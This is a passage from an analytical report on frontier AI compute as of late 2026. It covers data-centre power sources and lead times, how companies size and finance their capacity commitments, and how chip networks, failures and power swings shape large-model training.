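The model also bases its grid waiting times on the queue of power plants that want to connect, because there are no equally good data on large consumers. It leaves out differences in permitting and the cost of upgrading the grid, and the second omission favours the grid. It assumes that a developer can find hundreds or thousands of acres without delay, and that direct-current equipment is available at a scale that manufacturers don't yet supply. Size matters too, because gas becomes cheaper per kilowatt-hour in larger plants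 and solar hardly does. In eastern Colorado the two cost the same at about 30 MW, before any allowance for speed.

### SpaceXAI's turbines and its 1.2 GW plant

SpaceXAI used portable gas turbines, a power source the study doesn't model, because the grid could not supply Colossus 2 on the company's schedule. It placed them in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state border from the data centre. Gaffney (2026) explains in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that Mississippi had determined that portable equipment could run for up to a year without an air permit. By July 2026 regulators counted 69 turbines, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 MW. That is close to the roughly 1,744 MW that the whole Colossus 2 facility should need, based on Epoch AI's current estimate of its IT power.

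The company plans to replace the turbines with a permanent 1.2 GW gas plant. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *SpaceX оставит спорные газовые турбины ещё на год*, it intends to remove all 69 turbines by July 2027 and keep using them until then. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, links the plant to an expansion to a total of about 1.44 million GPUs.

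The plant will have only about two thirds of the capacity of the turbines it replaces, so it cannot run all of Colossus 2 even at its present size. The company will need other sources for the rest. Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power* reports that the company has asked TVA to supply more electricity directly to the campus. The company has also installed a very large battery. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counts 720 Tesla Megapacks in a satellite image from July. A battery is useful to any large training site because the chips in a synchronous run start and stop computing together, so demand can jump by thousands of watts per server within milliseconds, across all the servers at once.

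The turbines saved SpaceXAI a long wait but led to complaints from neighbours and lawsuits. Residents describe a constant drone like an aeroplane taking off, which a $7 million sound wall has done little to reduce. In April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over what it calls an unpermitted power plant. The US Department of Justice sided with the company, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. A judge has let the case proceed and residents have brought another over noise and vibration, but neither was resolved by 1 December (Lorica, 2026, *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*).

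The financial incentive to accept such conflicts is strong. Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that an AI data centre can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, opening a one-gigawatt data centre a year early would bring in $10–12 billion. The generators cost much less. Lorica mentions a report that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators. That is $2 billion per gigawatt, about a twentieth of the cost of a gigawatt of computing equipment and the building to house it.

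### Which shortage matters most

For a company choosing a site in late 2026, locations that will have power soon are the scarcest resource. Large transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers often have backlogs of several years. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines, though in their model they use three years, the fastest delivery a manufacturer has reported. Power equipment also takes longer to get than chips, which can go to any site that is ready rather than being tied to one location like a substation.

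For the industry as a whole, chips may be a tighter limit than electricity. Even if every delayed site got power tomorrow, many would probably have to wait for chips. To finish an AI chip, a manufacturer must mount the processor and several stacks of fast memory side by side on a common base, with thousands of tiny connections between them. This step, called advanced packaging, needs its own production lines, and TSMC runs most of them. A shortage of packaging or memory therefore holds back finished chips even when there are enough processors. New factories for either take years to build, so a sudden rise in orders mainly raises prices.

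Labour is harder to assess. Data centres, power plants and grid projects compete for the same electricians, and a design that saves time on equipment may be delayed by a shortage of people who can install it. Newkirk and colleagues point out that nearly all skilled workers in the field specialise in alternating current, which could delay the direct-current sites that do best in their model.

Local opposition affects which sites a company can use and how much it has to spend on them. Residents object to higher electricity bills as well as noise and pollution. A Virginia legislature report cited by Newkirk and colleagues found that data centres could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill. Anthropic has promised to cover the price increases that its data centres cause, including the cost of new grid infrastructure. This may help with bills, but Lorica points out that people living near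 a gas plant also bear burdens that don't appear on their bills. Opposition in Southaven has not so far stopped Colossus 2 from growing into the largest site in the world. It may have more effect at sites still waiting for permits, where a refusal would delay the developer before anything is running.

Some analysts think a determined builder can get past all these limits. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that SpaceX expects to have built about 13 GW of data centres in 2027, roughly as much as Google has built since 1999. They consider this possible and have identified sites for more than 9 GW. But only 3.6 GW was under construction in November 2026, and the rest would have to go from plan to operation in little more than a year. Completing even half of the 13 GW on schedule would be strong evidence that the usual lead times depend partly on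 how much a company will pay and how much legal risk it will take.

### How much capacity to commit to

Because of these lead times, a developer has to choose its capacity before it knows the demand. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. The best choice depends on the cost of an idle unit of capacity and the cost of being one unit short when customers or researchers want it.

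Suppose a missing unit costs 1.5 times as much as an idle one. The developer should keep adding capacity until the expected cost of one more unit equals the expected benefit. At the 60th percentile of forecast demand, there is a 60% chance that the next unit will stand idle, at a cost of 1, and a 40% chance that the developer will need it, which saves 1.5. Both come to 0.6, so this is the place to stop. In general:

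best percentile = cost of a missing unit ÷ (cost of a missing unit + cost of an idle unit)

The table applies this to a developer that thinks demand in three years is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3 GW. Costs are expected values, and 1 is the cost of a gigawatt standing idle:

| Commitment | Percentile of demand | Cost of idle capacity | Cost of missing capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
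| 1.2 GW | 10th | 0.01 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 2.0 GW | 50th | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 2.2 GW | 60th | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 2.8 GW | 90th | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

Committing to the median costs only 4% more than the best choice, so small errors near the best choice hardly matter. Planning for the 10th percentile costs twice as much, and would be right only if an idle unit cost nine times as much as a missing one. That can be true for a young company, because the last few idle units can bankrupt it, a risk the formula leaves out by assuming that each idle unit costs the same.

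A developer can also make idle capacity cheaper by securing the building early and ordering chips when demand is clearer. Epoch AI assumes that a gigawatt costs $38 billion, of which the building, land and utility works make up $12 billion, so an unneeded gigawatt costs about a third as much if its chips haven't been ordered. With the shortage cost unchanged, the best building capacity rises from the 60th percentile of forecast demand to about the 83rd, or 2.65 GW in the example. Anthropic now does roughly this, but it works only if chips are available at reasonably short notice.

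### OpenAI's early bets and Anthropic's caution

OpenAI committed early and on a very large scale. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of that year. Its Stargate programme has since passed its original 10 GW target and added plans for 3 GW in Georgia and 8 GW in Ohio.

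Anthropic was more careful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes a December 2025 interview in which chief executive Dario Amodei discussed the same trade-off. Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it had too little capacity, but could be unable to pay for its capacity if it had too much. Amodei said Anthropic planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth so that it could meet its obligations even if demand was weak.

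Amodei later said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but had seen growth at an 80-fold annual rate. A headline listed in Futurum's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* puts the company's revenue at that point at $30 billion a year. At a tenfold annual rate, demand multiplies by about 1.8 every three months, while at an 80-fold rate it triples. After one quarter at the faster rate, demand would be nearly 70% above the plan, and compute ordered in response would take another 12 to 18 months to arrive.

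Anthropic managed the gap partly by limiting customers' usage and partly by renting compute short-term. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in one quarter of 2026, at higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Much of Anthropic's new capacity comes from SpaceX, a competitor. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the two companies' agreements at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that SpaceX could give notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March, before most of the replacement capacity is ready.

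OpenAI had nearly 50% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's shortage alone doesn't prove that its policy was a mistake. A company that plans for the 10th percentile expects to run short nine times out of ten. If growth had been as slow as Anthropic had prepared for, OpenAI's commitments would have looked reckless. The stronger criticism of Anthropic is that its forecast was too narrow. In its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US regulator before selling shares to the public, Anthropic acknowledges that it has underestimated its compute needs in the past.

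### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic became less cautious in 2026. According to the S-1 figures in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the company had committed itself by June 2026 to buying at least $265.6 billion or so of goods and services, compared with $54.6 billion at the end of 2025. Over the same period, its leases that were signed but had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to about $321.4 billion. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion.

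The amended filing of 10 November puts the total at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing and the infrastructure that supports it. EconoTimes gives the schedule:

| Period | Amount |
|---|---|
| 12 months from 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Everything before 31 December 2030, including those 12 months | $451.6 billion |
| After that, nearly all by 2045 | About $449 billion |

Press reports from October give much lower totals, from $542 billion upwards, because they used an earlier version of the filing and counted different kinds of contract. Comparisons between companies also depend on whether the figures include leases that have not started and purchases that are subject to conditions. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or come with a right to terminate. Only $4.3 billion of that falls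 due by September 2027. These conditional or terminable commitments are a poor guide to how much capacity Anthropic will get or how much it will have to pay.

The company's income is much less certain than its obligations. Its revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and in the second quarter it earned a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute. But about 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It now offers businesses lower prices in return for fixed minimum payments over several years, which shifts part of the risk to them.

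Anthropic has also begun committing to buildings first and to most of the chips later, under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips. Because Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, a building it leases now can take whichever of them is available when it opens, as long as the power and cooling are suitable.

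The power contracts leave the least room for a change of plan. Anthropic leases chips through Broadcom for five years, but some of its agreements for power and buildings last 20 years, with payments that rise every year. Anthropic will therefore be paying in the 2040s for electricity to run chips that nobody has designed yet. Some of the agreements also require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use and to bear the full cost of fuel, with no upper limit. The developer of a gas plant needs a customer to accept such terms in order to borrow the money to build it.

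### When large sites are late

A company can commit to enough capacity and still run short, because large sites often open late. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both looking for much smaller sites. Anthropic had held talks about sites of 20–30 MW in Britain and the Nordic countries, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心* (李), which draws on CNBC reporting. OpenAI was also looking in the Nordic countries, and both companies were negotiating in the United States. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) attributes the search to delays at gigawatt projects. For comparison, Anthropic's agreement with the cloud company Nscale covers about 460 MW at a single site in West Virginia.

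Small sites are quicker because a building that already has power may have a few dozen megawatts available. Jabez Tan, head of research at the market analysis firm Structure Research, told CNBC that taking a few megawatts at such a site is often more practical than waiting for a large amount at one location. Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus, is investing more in small data centres for the same reason.

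Small data centres have plenty of compute for inference but too little for a frontier pre-training run. At the same ratio of capacity to power as Colossus 2, 25 MW of IT power supports about 30,000 H100-equivalents, which could deliver about 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is half the estimated training compute of GPT-4.5 and a fifth of that of Grok 4. Replacing a gigawatt site would take 40 sites of this size, each with its own lease, permits and maintenance staff. Lorica warns that small data centres have drawbacks of their own.

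Plans can also change while a site is on schedule. Microsoft took over an expansion of the Abilene campus that had been meant for OpenAI. As long as compute is scarce, another customer will quickly take a site with power, and the company that gave it up may have to wait years for an equivalent. Outsiders need to know who has signed the lease, because a planned building near a company's existing campus is weak evidence of that company's future capacity.

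This resale value also affects how much capacity a company should commit to. In a shortage, it can rent out capacity it doesn't need, as SpaceXAI does, so a surplus unit costs it little. That would justify committing to a higher percentile of demand. But if demand for AI falls everywhere at once, all the companies with spare capacity will try to rent it out at the same time, and its value will drop just when they need the money.

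### Whether finance is a limit

Money has not been the main obstacle for the largest developers so far. In Epoch AI's test case, Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. The debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and for five data centres. Lenders provided much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue shot up, so they were lending against expected growth.

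This is good evidence, but the lenders weren't relying on Anthropic alone. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it. Most of the lenders' risk therefore depends on whether Broadcom, an established and profitable business, can pay. Anthropic's S-1 confirms that cloud providers and chip partners have supported part of its expansion with capital or credit.

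Such arrangements let Anthropic sign leases for $321.4 billion while spending only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Developers, chip-leasing companies and cloud providers borrow the money, using Anthropic's promise to pay as security. The power plant is probably the riskiest part to finance. If Anthropic stopped paying, a lender could take the chips and lease them to someone else, but a gas plant built for one remote campus has few other customers.

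Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, enough to cover the next 12 months of commitments nearly twice over without any revenue. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56–63 billion before fees. Even with that money, Anthropic could pay for less than half of what falls due by the end of 2030, and the rest has to come from customers or new investors.

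Finance is therefore more likely to become a limit later than to be one now. If Anthropic's commitments were spread evenly after the first 12 months, it would owe about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, compared with revenue of about $68 billion a year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. Revenue would have to grow by more than 70% to cover those payments alone. Anthropic has recently grown many times faster than that, but it predicts slower growth in the S-1. Smaller developers probably reach this limit much sooner, because they don't have a company like Broadcom or Google to guarantee their debts.

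## How chips and networks shape model design

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide it among hundreds or thousands of chips. Every way of dividing it creates traffic between the chips, and a design that needs more traffic than the network can carry leaves the chips idle. Developers therefore have to choose a model that suits their cluster as well as their data.

### Four ways to split a model

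The first reason for splitting is memory. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, adds up the memory needed to train a dense model with 405 billion parameters. The parameters take about 810 gigabytes. The corrections to them and the running averages of earlier corrections take about 6,500 gigabytes, and the intermediate results take another 5,600. The total is close to 13 terabytes, about the combined memory of 160 H100s.

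A language model consists of layers that process text one after another, and most of the work in each layer is multiplication by large matrices of parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers can split the work along any of these lines:

| Split by | What each group or chip holds | What it sends | How often |
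|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A full copy of the model, with its own share of the text | Corrections to the parameters | Once per step |
| Layers | Some of the layers | Intermediate results for each token | At each boundary between groups |
| Matrices | A slice of every matrix | Partial results for each token | In every layer |
| Experts | Some of the experts | Tokens, and the experts' results | Twice in every expert layer |

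When developers split the training data across copies of a model, the copies have to add up their corrections so that they all make the same update. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter for each update. This traffic depends on the size of the model, not the amount of text, so there is less traffic per token when the copies process more text between updates.

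Splitting by layers needs little traffic. A large model represents each token as a list of roughly 10,000 numbers, and only that list crosses each boundary. The drawback is idle time, because the last group of chips has nothing to do until the first results reach it. Developers cut the text into small pieces that follow one another through the groups, which leaves

idle share = (groups − 1) ÷ (groups − 1 + pieces)

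With 8 groups, the chips are idle 47% of the time when there are 8 pieces and 10% of the time when there are 64. A newer schedule fills the remaining idle time with work that can wait, but it uses more memory.

Splitting the matrices puts much more load on the network. Each chip computes only part of the result of a multiplication, and in every layer the chips have to combine their parts before continuing, both when the model makes its prediction and when training works backwards through it. Splitting by experts can load the network as heavily. If the router sends each token to eight experts on other chips, eight lists of 10,000 numbers go out and eight come back, for a total of 160,000 numbers per token in one layer, compared with 10,000 at a boundary between groups of layers.

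Large runs combine all these methods. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that total traffic for a dense model is lowest when developers scale up the methods together. With 16 times as many chips, a developer would use twice as many copies of the model, twice as many groups of layers and four times as many slices of each matrix. Developers often also divide each document longer than about 8,000 tokens among chips.

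### Fast-link groups and mixture-of-experts models

Links inside a server or rack are much faster than the network outside it, five to ten times faster in Nvidia's systems. The usual H100 server joins eight chips this way, and an NVL72 rack joins 72. Google's TPU pods are far larger, with up to 9,216 chips for TPUv7, but each chip has direct links only to its neighbours, so a message to a distant chip passes through others. Developers try to spread a layer's matrices and experts only over chips in the same fast group, and to divide the model's layers or the data between groups, which communicate over the slower network.

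DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the size of a fast-linked group of chips matters. Each of its expert layers has 256 experts, and the router picks eight for each token, so each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 685 billion parameters. Nvidia's engineers spread the experts over 64 chips, four to a chip. With H100s this takes eight servers, and with standard software, moving tokens between them would take nearly half of each step. The engineers hid much of this delay by moving some tokens while the chips worked on others. That needs extra memory, so they also had to discard many intermediate results and recalculate them later. An NVL72 rack puts all 64 chips in one fast-linked group, so the overlapping is unnecessary.

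*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that, after tuning, each GB200 reaches 1,048 trillion FLOP per second and each H100 reaches 368 trillion. Most of that gap comes from the chips rather than the network. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak was only slightly higher on the GB200s, at about 21% compared with 19%. The H100 test also used four times as many chips, which makes high utilisation harder. Once the network was no longer the limit, ordinary CPUs slowed the GB200s because they could not issue instructions fast enough. When training a model of this size, then, good software can make up for most of the disadvantage of having only a small group of chips joined by fast links, though it takes a lot of engineering.

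The size of the group probably matters more for serving. As *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) explains, any chip may have to send tokens to any other, in amounts that depend on the router's choices. A model has to run all its layers before it can start the next token, so the user waits for every exchange. A model with 60 expert layers makes 120 exchanges per token.

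Serving such a model cheaply also requires many simultaneous users. If the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, an average expert receives one token in 32. Giving each expert 100 tokens at once therefore takes about 3,200 simultaneous conversations, all of which use memory. An NVL72 rack of GB200s has 13.8 terabytes of memory, while a server with eight H100s has 0.64. At one byte per parameter, the 6.5-trillion-parameter model that the 20-to-1 rule gives for Colossus 2 would fill about half of the rack, or more than ten of the H100 servers.

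A developer whose fast links connect only small groups of chips can still train models with many experts, but has reason to change the design. It can send each token to fewer experts, or limit the number of servers a token may reach, as DeepSeek did on chips with restricted links. It can also add a shared expert that processes every token, and the chips can run this expert while other tokens are in transit.

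Large buyers can change the hardware instead. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of about 83,000 GB200s in buildings designed for air cooling. Meta put 36 GPUs in each rack instead of 72, added two cooling racks beside each one, and cabled the GPU racks together in pairs so that groups of 72 GPUs could still share a fast network. It also fitted one CPU per GPU instead of one for every two, which made room for network cards that double each GPU's speed on the slower network to 100 gigabytes per second. Meta wanted the extra speed because it expected the cluster to become part of a 1 GW system.

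### Why adding chips eventually stops helping

A batch is the text that all the chips together process before each update of the model. The correction calculated from a batch is an estimate of the best change to the parameters. A larger batch makes the estimate less noisy, but beyond a certain size the improvement is too small to be worth the compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation from earlier research:

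progress per update = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, an update makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch raises that to two thirds, so the developer pays for twice as much arithmetic per update and gets a third more progress.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured this limit directly on models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took saved versions from different points in training, trained each one for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and found the largest batch that did not make the model worse. The limit was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. They then trained the smaller model again, increasing the batch size as the limit rose, and reached a slightly better result with 43% fewer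 updates.

Larger runs can use larger batches. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that puts the critical batch size at 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47. For the 34 trillion tokens that suit 100,000 H100s, this gives about 52 million tokens. This is a long extrapolation, because the paper applies the formula to at most 152 billion training tokens. Still, the limit on useful batch size shows why adding chips cannot shorten a run indefinitely.

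At that batch size, 34 trillion tokens take about 650,000 updates, which have to happen one after another. In a 100-day run each can last about 13 seconds. Suppose that each copy of the 1.7-trillion-parameter model occupies 1,000 chips, and that the developer adds copies to finish sooner. Each chip holds 1.7 billion parameters and has to receive about 6.8 gigabytes of corrections per update, at two bytes per number. At 45 gigabytes per second, roughly what Meta has measured between groups of H100s, this takes 0.15 seconds however many copies there are:

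| Chips | Tokens per copy per update | Arithmetic per update | Exchange of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 520,000 | 13 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| 1 million | 52,000 | 1.3 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| 10 million | 5,200 | 0.13 seconds | 0.15 seconds |

With ten million chips, the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic. Each copy of the model also has little more than one ordinary training document to divide among 1,000 chips. That leaves too few pieces to keep the groups of layers busy and makes the matrix multiplications too small to use the chips well. The developer could raise the batch size to keep the chips busy, but much of the extra arithmetic would be wasted.

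In practice, a company with more chips trains a larger model on more text, which postpones the fall in chip utilisation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated how far this can go in a three-month training run. With H100s and ordinary networks, utilisation starts to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP, twice what Colossus 2 could deliver in 100 days. Faster links move that point to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Above 10³¹ FLOP the run becomes impossible, because the delays in sending even small messages add up to more than three months.

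These limits are theoretical and could be wrong in either direction. The simulation is too optimistic in assuming that the router divides tokens perfectly evenly among the experts. But it may be too pessimistic about batch size. Under its theory, a hundredfold increase in compute roughly doubles the critical batch size, while the formula above gives about a threefold increase under the 20-to-1 rule. Developers could also build models with fewer, wider layers, since chips can share the work within a layer but have to go through the layers in order. It is uncertain whether such models learn as well.

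### Why the slowest chip sets the pace

In synchronous training, fast chips have to wait for slow ones, so mixing generations wastes capacity. A cluster with 50,000 H100s and 50,000 GB200s has a nominal capacity of 175,000 H100-equivalents. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the GB200s run at the pace of the H100s and the cluster performs like 100,000 H100s, a loss of 43%.

A developer can avoid much of this loss by running each copy of the model on one kind of chip and giving the faster copies more text. But Nvidia's best layouts for DeepSeek-V3 split the layers into eight groups on H100s and four on GB200s, with different number formats and communication software. Training on both at once would mean maintaining two systems and keeping them synchronised, so it is usually simpler to use the older chips for something else. Mixing chips is less of a problem when their speeds are similar,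 as with the GB200s and B300s at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI estimates have about the same 8-bit speed.

Chips of the same generation can also slow each other down if some receive less power. When a switchboard in Meta's cluster nears its power limit, the control software slightly slows all the chips on that switchboard, because slowing a few of them a lot would delay the whole job. Ardestani and colleagues found that uneven placement of equipment left 5–10% of the power supply unused, because the most heavily loaded switchboards determined how much power every chip could safely draw.

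Meta also decided to run all its chips below full power. Cutting a GB200's power by 17%, from 1,200 to 1,000 watts, slows it by about 5% and allows more chips to run on the same supply. Meta's model predicted a 9% gain for the cluster as a whole. Going much lower is a mistake for work that depends on memory speed, which is unaffected at 1,000 watts but drops by 15% at 800.

### Hardware failures

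A failure can stop an entire synchronous run. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour.

The standard protection is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and everything else needed to resume training. After a failure, the developer replaces the broken machine, and all the chips load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the repeated work but takes more time.

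Hardware has become somewhat more reliable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 figures work out at 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. The later job spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. Meta reduced faults in the computing part of the GPU, previously the main cause of interruptions, to 7% of the total. GPU memory became the main cause, at 23%.

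The hardest faults to find are those where a chip produces wrong numbers but keeps running. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to only seven machines, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

At 100,000 GPUs, the time needed to recover from failures becomes a problem. Keeping spare machines on standby saves up to five minutes of finding replacements. But reconnecting the chips takes about 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds with 16,000, and the first step after a restart is slow. Salpekar and colleagues put the whole delay at up to 10 minutes. They expect a failure every 18 minutes, so a run that restarts completely each time would do useful work only 44% of the time, or less once repeated work is included.

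When some chips fail, the rest of the cluster can continue training. In a test with 98,000 H100s, Meta trained 12 copies of a model on 8,192 chips each and deliberately stopped one copy. The other 11 resumed training after a short stall. When the stopped copy returned, it fetched the current parameters from a healthy copy and contributed a correction of zero for one step, after which it was identical to the others. In smaller tests on 256 GPUs, repeated failures did not clearly affect the finished model's quality.

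Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises useful time to 80%, but the result depends heavily on the failure rate. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes instead of every 18. The same calculation then gives:

| Method | Useful time, failure every 18 minutes | Useful time, failure every 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Restart everything (10-minute stall) | 44% | 80% |
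| Continue with the other copies (3-minute stall) | 80% | 93% |

Assuming a three-minute stall is also slightly optimistic. In the test, the failure delayed training by about three minutes, and the return of the missing copy added another 100 seconds. Meta found ways to halve the first delay but had not yet tried them at full scale. With the measured delays, useful time would be about 72% at the higher failure rate.

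This method gives developers another reason to prefer models that need fewer chips per copy, because each failure then takes fewer chips out of the run. But each copy has to hold the entire model, so a copy with too few chips runs out of memory. Meta settled on 10 to 20 copies. Still larger clusters have been studied only in simulations. *SPARe* (2026) combines checkpoints with some duplicated work and predicts a 40–50% improvement in training time on 600,000 H100s.

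### Power swings

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, attributes the sudden jumps in a training site's power demand to all its chips alternating between arithmetic, which takes a lot of power, and communication, which takes little. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power drops by about 80% within milliseconds when it pauses to communicate. If 100,000 H100s at 700 watts each paused together, demand would fall by 56 MW. The chips are never perfectly aligned and their power supplies soften the change slightly, but Nvidia notes that power plants need one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

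Regular swings can also set off oscillations in the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes an oscillation of about 0.4 cycles per second that the Virginia utility Dominion recorded and at first mistook for a grid stability problem. Dominion traced a faster oscillation, which lasted about two hours, to backup power equipment in a data centre, so training is not always the cause.

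On 4 May 2026, NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, issued an alert about large computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the organisation had observed sudden drops in demand and significant oscillations that developed within seconds, too fast for operators to react. The alert listed seven actions for grid companies, including better models of how these loads behave. The companies had to reply, but they face no penalty for not carrying out the actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

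Developers have several ways to smooth power demand. Meta fills the pauses with dummy calculations that can draw nearly 800 watts per GB200. In a test on a whole training cluster, this removed the swings and slowed training by less than 3%, but it wastes electricity and can interfere with recovery from failures. In Meta's 98,000-GPU test, the smoothing software added 45 seconds to the stall. The GB200 has built-in controls that limit how fast its power rises and falls, and *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that spreads a change over 30 seconds or more. Batteries like those at Colossus 2 can smooth demand for a whole site.

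A model design that lets chips communicate while they calculate has shorter pauses, so it reduces power swings as well as training time.

### Hooker's hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example was neural networks. Researchers had most of the important ideas by the 1980s, but the computers of the time were poor at the arithmetic neural networks require, and progress became rapid only when researchers began using graphics chips designed for video games. She warned that specialised AI chips would make it more expensive to try ideas that didn't fit them.

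Today's chips are best at multiplying large matrices, which favours some model designs over others. In Nvidia's measurements, this multiplication took about 70% of the time in a dense Llama model but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model whose small experts create more overhead. The mixture-of-experts idea dates from the early 1990s but became common in leading language models only in the 2020s. Hardware explains only part of that delay, since nobody in the 1990s was trying to train models large enough to need it.

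The later success of mixture-of-experts models is also the best evidence against a strong version of Hooker's argument. These models spread even though the servers available, with chips in groups of eight, suited them badly. On H100s, DeepSeek-V3 reached 368 trillion FLOP per second per chip, compared with about 450 trillion for the dense model in Meta's 98,000-GPU test, and without careful tuning the gap would have been much larger. But *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* cites savings of around tenfold in training cost compared with dense models of the same quality, which made it worthwhile to write special software. Hardware makers also adapt to ideas that have already proved valuable, and the NVL72 has since removed much of the communication problem.

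Mamba, a design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it, is a less clear case of hardware shaping model design. It resembles older recurrent networks, which lost ground partly because they did not let chips process many tokens of a text at once. Mamba's inventors reorganised the calculation to suit GPUs, and Nvidia now combines Mamba with the standard design in its Nemotron-3 models.

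Hooker's argument is therefore most convincing for ideas with moderate benefits. If a new design needs 30% less arithmetic but halves utilisation, training takes 40% longer on existing chips. A developer would probably drop the design after a small test, and chip designers would have no successful model as evidence that different hardware was worth building.

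## Training one model across several sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can divide a training run between several sites. The network between the sites then determines which training methods will work. Ordinary synchronous training still works over dedicated fibre if the developer splits the work suitably. Internet connections carry much less data, so they require different methods, and the runs that scattered contributors have completed with those methods are far below the frontier.

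The terms for training across several sites are not standardised. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" for training across one company's sites and "decentralised" for training by many independent contributors, while Epoch AI uses "decentralised" for both.

### Bandwidth and distance

When sites split the training text between them, they have to exchange their corrections to the parameters at every update. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the corrections total 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. A 1 terabit per second link takes 16 seconds to carry them, and a 10 terabit per second link takes 1.6 seconds.

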